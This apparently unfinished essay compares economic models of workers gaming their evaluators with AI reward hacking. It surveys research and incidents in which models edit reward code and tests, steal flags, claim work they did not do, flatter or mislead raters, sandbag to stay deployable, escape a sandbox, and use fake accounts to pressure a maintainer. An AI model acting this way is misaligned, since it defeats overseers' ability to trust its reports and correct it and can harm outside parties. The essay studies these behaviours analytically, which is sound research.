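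Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every sufficiently capable agent is dishonest, in that it predicts what the evaluator will believe and gives that as its answer. An agent is sufficiently capable only if it chooses the best answers for its training reward however conditions change. A real system that falls short of this might still answer honestly. For yes-or-no questions, the evaluator must also be more likely than not to make the mistake. If the reviewer missed the bug only 40% of the time, the honest answer would still earn more reward on average.

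An evaluator that makes no mistakes in training does not guarantee an honest agent either. An honest agent and one that predicts the evaluator's judgments earn the same reward in training, even if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere. Training that has no other way of choosing between them may produce either one. The theorem does not establish how likely each outcome is.

In this model, the agent's answer has no effect on the evaluator's judgement. The reviewer would miss the bug whatever the agent said. The agent exploits the error without causing it. By the earlier test, it is gaming the evaluator, because it would get the same score if it left the evaluator alone. To show an agent causing an error, the diagram would need another arrow, from the answer to the evaluator's judgement. Developers could test for this effect by having some reviewers record a verdict before they see the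 agent's answer. If reviewers who see the answer before giving a verdict miss the bug more often, the answer is causing mistakes.

Training reviewers better would reduce the mistakes that an agent can exploit. But if the answer itself misleads them, having them judge the program without seeing the answer may be more effective.

Some mistakes come from the rater's working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that prolonged strain can change which answers raters reward, whether or not the answers agree with anyone's opinions. Raters who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias, so checking whether they agree with one another would not remove it. An agent could exploit this shared bias without having caused the strain.

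### Hard cases

As with the flattering coding agent, whether flattery counts as gaming or manipulation depends on whether it changes what the rater believes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats sycophancy as a feature of raters' preferences that training amplifies, rather than a failure of the reward model to learn those preferences. On that account, sycophancy is gaming. But if raters who see only a program expect it to have three bugs, while raters who also read the agent's flattering message expect one, the message has manipulated the second group. Whether a flattering answer is a failure also depends on whose interests count. If a user enjoys agreement and wants it, her high score is accurate, and the answer is a failure only if the principal wanted something else.

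If the designers relied on complete reports, a report that omits a failure breaks that condition and counts as input tampering. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) classifies both a falsified report and a hidden observation this way. But if the rater asked for a one-line summary and knows that such summaries leave out minor failures, an omission may not mislead her. Whether it does depends on what she infers from silence, as in the installation examples.

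Omissions also make it hard to tell tampering from neglect. An agent might delete an error message or never turn on the logging that would have recorded one. Kumar and colleagues concede that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to preserve the conditions that feedback needs. They can measure how corrupted the feedback is and compare agent designs, but some corruption would occur even if the agent had no incentive to tamper.

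A recommender system that changes its users' tastes is the hardest case, because the clicks it earns are real. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of moderate posts and 20% of outraged ones, but after a week of seeing only outraged posts she clicks on 50% of them. Over four weeks, at 100 posts a week, showing her only moderate posts earns 120 clicks and showing her only outraged posts earns 170. The system gains by changing her opinions, which lie on the path from the posts to the clicks in the diagram. It has tampered with the designers' measure of success if they wanted to serve the tastes she started with, but not if they wanted clicks from whatever person she became, even if the change is bad for her.

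*Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding such a system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. In the example, outraged posts would then score 80 and moderate ones 120, so the system would gain nothing by changing her opinions. *Discovering Agents* (2022) disputes whether this removes the incentive. If designers train the model on past clicks, those clicks may already reflect how posts change people. The system would then adapt to how users can be influenced, and on one plausible reading it would still be influencing them in pursuit of a goal.

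Removing a system's incentive to influence people would not stop the influence. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) tested a related method in a simulation where people's tastes shift towards the topics they see most. When the system had no incentive to change tastes, they drifted more slowly but did not stop drifting, because a system that predicts people's interests accurately keeps showing them the same topics.

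## What experiments with AI systems have found

A causal diagram can show that a system might gain by tampering, but not how often a real system will do it. Researchers have measured this in language models, and the right interpretation of their results depends on what led to the behaviour. Some experimenters reward a behaviour in training to see what other behaviour follows. Others prompt it, by suggesting it or by telling the model what will count as success. The behaviour is spontaneous if nobody trained the model to do it or asked for it. Prompted cheating shows what a system can do, but is a worse guide than spontaneous cheating to what its users can expect.

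### Changing the code that scores the work

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether a model trained in mild dishonesty would go on to tamper with its own reward. They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on a series of tasks that it could exploit. Early tasks rewarded it for echoing a user's political views, and later ones for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave it a kind of task it had not trained on, with access to the program that computed its reward. It edited the program to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that might have exposed the edit. A comparison model that had not trained on the series never raised its own reward this way in 100,000 trials.

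The model was trained to be dishonest in milder ways, but it began tampering without being trained to. It did so rarely, in about one trial in 730. When Denison and colleagues retrained the model not to flatter users, it tampered less but did not stop. This is good evidence that one kind of dishonesty can lead to another, but weak evidence about how often that happens in practice, since developers do not set out to reward each milder form of dishonesty.

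In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues chose real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training in which a model could trick the tests into reporting success. They first taught a model about such tricks, then trained it on the tasks with reinforcement learning. The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour also became worse in other settings. When asked to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time, although training had never rewarded sabotage.

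Whether a model's cheating in training leads to wider misbehaviour seems to depend on how the instructions present the cheating. When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated on nearly every task, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. In one condition the models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though their instructions never mentioned this. The table shows how the models behaved on new problems after training.

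| Model | Could overwrite tests during training | Overwrote tests when able to | Solved problems when unable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The tampering began spontaneously, and training then reinforced it. The models that learned to tamper ended up much worse at programming (last column).

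From the first steps of training, the models often replaced the tests with real ones, which their own programs then failed. After about ten steps they had mostly switched to honest attempts, which rarely succeeded on such hard problems. From about the 25th step they replaced the tests with ones that passed whatever the program did, and this soon became their main approach. Both models followed the same pattern in five repetitions. Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but the models may have been imitating programmers, who often write tests alongside their code. If so, training turned a harmless habit into tampering because tampering was rewarded.

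Solving problems honestly earned too little reward to compete with tampering. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer, returned to tampering. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could count towards each update of the model, tampering began sooner when the limit was lower. This resembles the Chicago schools, where pressure raised cheating only in classrooms with weak results. It also complicates Wang and Huang's conjecture that manipulation becomes more attractive as an agent's capacity grows, because here the agent that was better at the task had less reason to manipulate.

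Wu and Tang deliberately left the tests open to editing to make tampering easy to see, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often developers do the same. They acknowledge that restricting access is generally simpler than their own remedy, which penalises signs of cheating in a model's internal activity. They found that an internal pattern associated with taking shortcuts tracked the tampering closely, while one associated with deception tracked it only weakly.

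### How often current models cheat

Other researchers test finished models without training them to cheat. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a benchmark of 25 scenarios in which agents carry out ordinary tasks. The benchmark's cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
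|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The cheating rates in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) are mostly not rates of reward tampering, because the benchmark counts other behavior as cheating too. Tampering with the scorer is reward tampering. Reaching a goal in a way that undermines it is gaming, because the scorer still works as built. The benchmark also counts crossing a boundary, which may have nothing to do with the evaluation.

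In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The deletion was gaming because it did free up space. Leaving out the report would be tampering only if the evaluator relied on getting one. The headline rate combines all these cases, so a model with a rate of 8% may interfere with scorers much less often than that, and two models with the same rate may cheat in different ways.

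The estimates are also imprecise. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain, though the gap between the top and bottom of the table is clear. Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Opus 5. This seems to conflict with *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, in which Rogero (2026) concluded in September that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. Both findings could be right, because a developer can reduce cheating on familiar kinds of task while the cheating that remains becomes harder to spot.

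Cheating rates are much higher in hacking exercises, where a model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, reports finding cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate at 14.1% for GPT-5.4, one of five models in the study.

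Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 such exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the flag from the evaluation system's files.

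Cases where a model steals the answer are hard to classify. The scorer still works as designed, which suggests gaming, but a stolen flag is no longer evidence that the model can break into a system, just as the Greenville students' scores were no longer evidence that they knew geography.

Kouremetis also tested two sets of instructions against cheating. One told the models to solve each exercise legitimately, and a harsher one listed prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure. Under the harsher version, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four models cheated more when warned. Probing the evaluation system, which is more worrying than searching the web, made up a larger share of the cheating that remained.

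Auditors' methods also matter. Kouremetis mentions an audit by NIST, the American standards agency, that found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from a well-known set of hacking exercises. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks. Agents could game the tests by writing the expected answers into a program, or tamper with them by editing the test files. A language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests helped very little.

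Agents also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before they had seen any teammate's work. No one had suggested cheating, but the agents could infer from the instructions that a cheat would be accepted if it passed those tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

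Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Cheating also carried over to a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating rate of single agents may therefore be a poor predictor of how a team of them will behave.

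In July 2026, agents cooperated in this way without any experimenter's help. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

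### Winning over the people who give the score

When people score a system's work, the system can earn higher scores by making bad work more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models in the usual way to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. They then gave human evaluators between three and ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. Training raised the evaluators' approval without making the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

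In Lang and colleagues' terms, $J_{obs}$ rose while $J$ did not, so the evaluators' overestimation must have grown. The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, for example with selective or invented evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to check. Wen and colleagues had not asked the models to do any of this. These evaluators also had not supplied the rewards, so a model can learn to mislead people who had no part in its training.

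Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot by rewarding it for approval from users simulated by another language model. Some of these users approved of harmful answers, such as encouragement of a bad habit. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the chatbot learned to recognise and manipulate them to gain approval, while behaving well towards everyone else.

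Spot checks could easily miss this behaviour. An auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The users were simulated, so the experiment does not measure how many real people would reward such behaviour.

Flattery is the most familiar way to win approval. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups it with wordiness as a surface feature that happens to raise scores, and places rewriting tests at the other end of an escalating scale. Evidence from real users suggests that flattery can be more than a surface feature. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

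The researchers then ran experiments with 1,604 participants, many of whom discussed personal conflicts with a model. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, and they rated these answers as better. The researchers had set the models to flatter, so the experiments do not measure how often models do so on their own. But they show that flattery can change people's beliefs as well as raise the scores they give, so it is rater manipulation as well as gaming.

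Gray Swan now measures sycophancy alongside cheating, and reports a sycophancy rate of 17.0% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. This rate measures the model's behaviour on set tasks. To find out whether the flattery changed anyone's judgement, researchers would need to compare people who saw it with people who did not, as Cheng and colleagues did.

### Misreporting the work

A busy evaluator may read only the agent's own report. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared each report with the record of which files the agent had opened. In two-thirds of runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four-fifths of those runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. More than half of all runs therefore ended with a misleading report,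 although nobody had prompted the agents to mislead.

The false reports hid worse work, since agents that overclaimed missed planted defects almost twice as often as agents that opened every file. Letting agents delegate to other agents increased the number of files covered but did not make the reports more honest.

Serious cases are less common in everyday use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. The two rates are compatible because NolanSmyth and colleagues counted any undisclosed gap in a long review, while Zhang counted only severe cases across all kinds of coding work.

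In one of Zhang's examples, an agent had to update a set of tests. It deleted one that was failing, then reported that the update was complete. It had mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning just before the report, so it had not simply forgotten it. Such records can sometimes help distinguish active tampering from neglect, a problem that concerned Kumar and colleagues, because a clean report alone is consistent with both.

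### Pressure on a human gatekeeper

The closest parallel to office politics comes from a hacking exercise that AISI ran in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. AISI deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

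*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project. No real-world harm resulted. The exercise called for hacking, but nobody had asked the model to attack outsiders.

The fake accounts were an influence activity aimed at the maintainer, who could approve the code. They were also a form of signal jamming, since they made the code appear to have support it lacked. They were not reward tampering, because the maintainer had no part in scoring the exercise. The model sought the maintainer's approval as a step towards the flag.

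Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. This was true in the replays but had been false in July. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack.

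Other companies' models gave similar results. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count such attacks as evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

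## How far the comparison holds

Chicago teachers changed their pupils' answers, and the coding models that Wu and Tang trained replaced the tests they had to pass. The cases look alike, but the economic theory applies to AI systems only if the argument behind it works for them too. That argument has three premises:

1. The score depends on something the agent can affect besides the task.
2. The agent's behaviour responds to the score.
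3. At the margin, corrupting the evaluation raises the score more cheaply than work does.

If all the premises hold, the agent puts some effort into corrupting the evaluation. They hold for the employee who doctors her record, because she can alter it, she wants the promotion, and a first small embellishment takes almost no effort. In AI training, any of the premises can fail, but some can also hold more strongly than in an office.

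| Part of the economic models | Nearest part of AI training | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses how much to work and how much to falsify | Training strengthens some behaviour, and the system makes choices within a task | Partly, since training can do the choosing |
| Stake (b) | How strongly training reinforces behaviour for each extra unit of score | Partly, since the system need not want the score |
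| Signal weight (φ) | The slope of the reward model, or the pass mark of a test suite | Closely |
| Interpretive adjustment | Developers' revisions of the reward | Poorly while the reward model stays fixed |
| Manipulation that costs more the more the agent does | The difficulty of finding an exploit, then almost nothing | Poorly |
| Career concerns | Retraining or release that depends on test results | Partly, if later consequences affect the system's behaviour |
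| Wages and the freedom to leave | Nothing | Not at all |
| Courts and social norms | Knowledge of norms from human writing, and developers' rules | Partly, since the penalties are missing |

An employee can nearly always reach the people who judge her, but an AI system may not be able to. Everitt and colleagues point out that tampering can occur when the agent acts in the same environment that computes its reward. If a fixed reward model runs on a separate computer, a system that only writes text can exploit the reward model's mistakes but cannot change the model. Developers therefore have some control over whether the first premise holds.

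### An evaluator that does not adjust

A fixed reward model gives a particular answer the same score no matter how often systems exploit the model. Like the naive manager, it does not lower its scores to account for manipulation, so developers who trust those scores may release a worse system.

Many training algorithms take each attempt's score, subtract the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, and reinforce the attempts that scored above that average. Suppose that two of eight attempts tamper with the tests and score 1, while six honest attempts fail and score 0. The average is 0.25, so each tampering attempt counts as +0.75 and each honest one as −0.25. If seven of the eight later tamper, the average rises to 0.875, so each tampering attempt counts as only +0.125, but the one honest attempt counts as −0.875. The employee whose manager expects embellishment likewise gains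 little by embellishing but would lose by stopping.

Developers can also anticipate a system's response before they train it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, model this as a game in which the designer of the reward moves first. Training usually penalises a system for drifting far from its original behaviour. Its best response to a reward $r$ is then to give each answer $y$ a new probability

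$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;p_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where a smaller β means stronger pressure from the reward. Suppose a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values them at 1 and 2. With β = 1, a reward equal to those values raises the share of neutral answers only to 23%. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%, which serves the user better even though they exaggerate her preference. The designer here corrects for the system's inertia rather than for manipulation. Against reward hacking, the method relies on a cap on the reward.

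### Does the system have to want the reward?

The employee embellishes her record because she wants a promotion. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that AI systems will not generally want reward in this way. He uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably prefers reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward.

In one of Turner's examples, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognising litter and reaching for it, but nothing has strengthened thoughts about the button. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no reason to seize it. It also has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press the button instead of binning rubbish.

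One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce systems that pursue reward. Turner replies that the same argument would apply to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who make that their overriding aim. And if an agent gets its reward only by reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, training selects for seeking red objects just as strongly as for seeking reward.

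The economic argument can hold despite this objection because it requires only that behaviour respond to the score, and selection is enough to produce that response. Suppose β = 0.1 in the formula above, and a system earns 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. At first, the system tampers with the tests in one attempt out of 1,000.

| Problem | Stage | Tampers | Solves honestly | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
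| Hard | Before training | 0.1% | 1.9% | 98.0% |
| Hard | After training | 5.0% | 94.8% | 0.2% |
| Nearly impossible | Before training | 0.1% | 0.01% | 99.89% |
| Nearly impossible | After training | 87.3% | 8.7% | 4.0% |

Training multiplies tampering and honest success by the same factor, so whichever was more common at the start stays more common. Wu and Tang's results fit this pattern, since one of their models kept solving the easier problems honestly. The calculation makes no assumptions about what the system wants. It probably understates the advantage of tampering, because one trick can work on every problem while skill improves slowly.

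Whether a system pursues reward still affects what it does when circumstances change. An employee who wants a promotion will look for a new route if her manager closes the old one, but a system that has only learned a trick may keep repeating it after it stops working. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's argument, against Turner, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A clear case is a program that searches ahead for the moves with the highest predicted reward. Turner's essay covers methods that adjust behaviour directly, which are common in training language models, but he had not yet analysed training that starts from a language model.

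That gap turned out to matter, because a language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted that reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system whose main goal is reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its training, before safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing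 tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The trend also appeared, on average, in trivial choices such as single or double quotation marks. There was much less change in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership. In another model, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

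This is good evidence that training can make a system sensitive to its evaluator's tastes, like Prendergast's yes-men. The evidence comes from one production training run and mostly short tasks, and it does not refute Turner. The model that broke its promise also finished its task, so it did not have to choose between the task and the reward. The method also cannot distinguish a system that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

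In *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward from fixed habits left by training. Claude Fable 5, for example, struggles to drop certain verbal habits even after explaining why they do not work on a particular user. Nostalgebraist says that models pursue reward flexibly mainly in situations that look like graded exercises, and rarely in ordinary work. Bronson Schoen, one of Højmark's co-authors, replies in the comments that users regularly encounter reward hacking in everyday coding too. Both accept that models can adapt to what they believe a grader wants.

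The economic models describe an employee who embellishes only while it serves her interests, so she stops at once if her stake falls to zero. If an AI system's tampering were a reflex, it would continue until further training removed it, and lowering the stake would not have the effect the theory predicts.

### The price of cheating

In the economic models, manipulation uses up working time and each additional act takes more effort than the last, so the employee mixes manipulation with work. For an AI system, most of the effort may go into finding an exploit. Once the system has learned during training an edit that makes every test pass, repeating it takes a few lines of code, and every copy of the system can do it.

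Finding the exploit is also easier for a system that practises on a large scale than for an employee, who gets far fewer attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, the chance of missing it in all of 50,000 attempts is less than 1%.

Modest obstacles therefore reduce an employee's embellishment but may not reduce a system's reward tampering. If embellishment takes twice as much effort, the employee does half as much of it. If an exploit takes a hundredth of the effort of honest work, doubling that effort still leaves the exploit far easier, and the system has no reason to use it less. Developers may see no benefit from making tampering harder until they make it very hard or impossible. Reliable penalties could change this, but they require someone to detect the tampering.

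The loss also takes a different form. Influence activities in a firm mostly use up time people could have spent working. Wu and Tang's models spent hardly any effort on tampering, and the loss was the programming skill they failed to learn.

### Persuading an evaluator and replacing one

No matter how well the employee embellishes her record, her manager still decides how to interpret it and can give it less weight. In the updating rule, embellishment adds φm to an estimate that still rises with quality. If an agent gains full control of the channel that delivers its reward, a constant replaces the whole expression, and the agent gets the maximum reward whatever work it does.

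Everitt and colleagues mention an experiment in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains became so addicted to pressing the button that activated them that they forgot to eat and sleep. The nearest case in a firm is an executive who gains power over the board that sets executive pay. But that executive still depends on the firm having money, and shareholders or courts can intervene. Evidence about office politics is therefore a poor guide to how an agent with full control of its reward would behave.

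### A system with a career

Developers use test results to decide whether to retrain or release a system, much as employers use a manager's record to set the next wage. But ordinary training rewards a system only for its current task, so the prospect of retraining or release gives it a reason to act differently only if it has acquired a goal that those decisions would affect.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) looked for signs of this in o3's written reasoning. During the same stage of training that Højmark and colleagues studied, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, although the model reasoned more about scoring and oversight in general.

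One of the alignment tests comes close to a career concern. The model learns that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above some threshold or, in a second version, below it. Reasoning about being tested increased markedly over training only in the first version, where the model could stay eligible for release by doing badly. Misbehaviour in this test rose from 1.7% of runs at the end of that training to 10.8% in the released model, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the consequences for deployment were at least part of the reason. Unlike Holmstrom's managers, who try to look more able than they are, this system sometimes tried to look less able, as factory workers do when they slow down so that their managers won't raise the quota.

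The employers in Holmstrom's model also observe all of a manager's output, so they judge the same work they pay for. Developers judge a system by separate tests, which it may recognise. Suppose a system cheats 10% of the time in use and in tests it doesn't recognise, but only 2% of the time in tests it does recognise. If it recognises 20% of tests, developers will measure a cheating rate of 8.4%. If it recognises 90% of them, they will measure 2.8%, although its behaviour in use is unchanged. To adjust for this when interpreting the results, developers would need to know how often the system recognises a test.

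A model's written reasoning may not reveal whether it is trying to game its evaluation. In a test that gave o3 a reason to falsify logs, later training cut misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7% and reasoning about scoring or oversight from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have become honest, or it may have stopped writing such reasoning down. In real use, OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

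### Wages, exit and the law

In the economic models, a fixed wage gives the employee a reason to take the job and protects her from bad luck. An AI system needs neither the inducement nor the protection. Setting risk aversion to zero in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus rate removes the noise term. Luck is then no longer a reason to keep incentives weak, though unmeasured work still is.

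*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points to another difference. An employee brings her own interests to the job, whereas designers choose an AI system's goal, so in principle the system's goal matches their own. The goals conflict when designers train the system on a reward that differs from what they want. The paper calls a system "weakly strategic" if it scores well on that reward even where this reduces value for people. A "strongly strategic" system would also rewrite its reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people.

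Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a flawed reward to an incomplete contract. Even a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Nobody can foresee every such case, and some conditions are too costly to write down or impossible to verify. Reward designers face the same limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard flawed rewards as routine rather than accidental.

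When a contract cannot cover everything, one solution is to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears the consequences of every decision. Similarly, an AI system that tags photographs for a social network might also be rewarded for the network's size and advertising revenue, and penalized for bad publicity. This would broaden what the score measures, but the system would not be an owner, because it would receive a number that represents the profits rather than the profits themselves, and it might still be able to falsify that number.

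Employees and AI systems also differ in how their terms can be changed later. An employee may demand payment before she agrees to a new contract, while developers can in theory just replace a system's reward. But a strongly strategic system that foresaw the change might withhold information to keep its old reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers may need to plan the first reward with such a "buyout" in mind.

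Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main argument concerns law and custom. Suppose a contract pays a mover for every box she carries across a room, and a vase later appears in her path. She walks around it, although the contract never mentions vases, because courts and customs fill the gap. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. A robot with the same reward would knock it over. A rule against breaking things would not be enough, since breaking the vase might be justified if the boxes held medical equipment that patients urgently needed. They conclude that AI systems must be able to work out what a community's norms require in each case.

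Language models have since learned a lot about such norms from human writing, but they do not face the mover's penalties. Mythos 5's attacks in AISI's simulations suggest that a system can know a norm and still not follow it.

### Would an agent gain by blinding its evaluator?

Wang and Huang offer the most formal version of the comparison. To prove that agents neglect unmeasured work, they divide the weight an agent gives each dimension of quality by that dimension's true worth. The ratio is 1 − λ for unmeasured work and higher for measured work, so agents shift effort toward what is measured.

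They also argue that this distortion grows without bound as agents get more tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If half of all pairs interact, 10 tools create about 33 dimensions and 100 tools create 2,575. Evaluators who can cover three dimensions per tool would then cover about 90% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 12% with 100.

But lower coverage does not always increase distortion, even in their own model. The next table uses the earlier example, where λ is 0.5, every dimension has a true worth of 1, and the score gives each covered dimension a weight of 2.

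| Share of dimensions covered | Total quality, compared with the best possible |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 97.8% |
| 50% | 89.4% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 12% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 98.1% |
| 0% | 100% |

The damage is greatest at 25% and then shrinks. If the evaluation covers nothing, only the principal's real aims guide the agent, and it weighs them correctly. This result relies on Wang and Huang's assumption that the agent always spends its whole budget. A real agent that nobody evaluated might do very little.

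Their conjecture that agents above some level of capability will degrade the evaluation has a more basic problem. In their stated objective, covering a dimension adds $\lambda r_i$ to what the agent receives for each unit of quality there. If the evaluation stops covering it, that term disappears and nothing replaces it, so the agent can only lose, however it then divides its effort. With one covered dimension, one uncovered dimension and a budget of 10, the agent's payoff is 10, and it would fall to 4.5 if the agent made the covered dimension impossible to assess. A bigger budget would increase the loss. Under the model as written, then, no agent has a reason to degrade its evaluation, even if doing so used none of its budget.

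The conjecture can hold if we instead assume that the evaluator gives the usual score to work it cannot assess. When the evaluator can assess both dimensions, an agent with a budget of 10 puts 5 into each and gets a payoff of 13.4. If the agent could, at no cost, make the second dimension impossible to assess, it would move most of its effort to the first and still get the usual score on the second, raising its payoff to 14.5.

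If spoiling the evaluation instead takes 2 units of effort, it is worthwhile only when the agent's budget is above 10. Wang and Huang conjectured this kind of threshold. When the budget crosses it, true quality drops from 8.9 to 7.2 and does not recover until the budget reaches 14.5. Wang and Huang call such a range, in which a more capable agent produces worse results, a "capability trap".

Coverage could also fall without such a motive, because more capable agents produce longer, more complex work that is harder to check. But an agent gains by hiding its work only if the evaluator gives hidden work enough credit. If a rater treats an empty log as a probable failure, the agent gains nothing by hiding its work, as in Lang and colleagues' example of the suppressed error messages.

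## Restricting the evaluator's discretion

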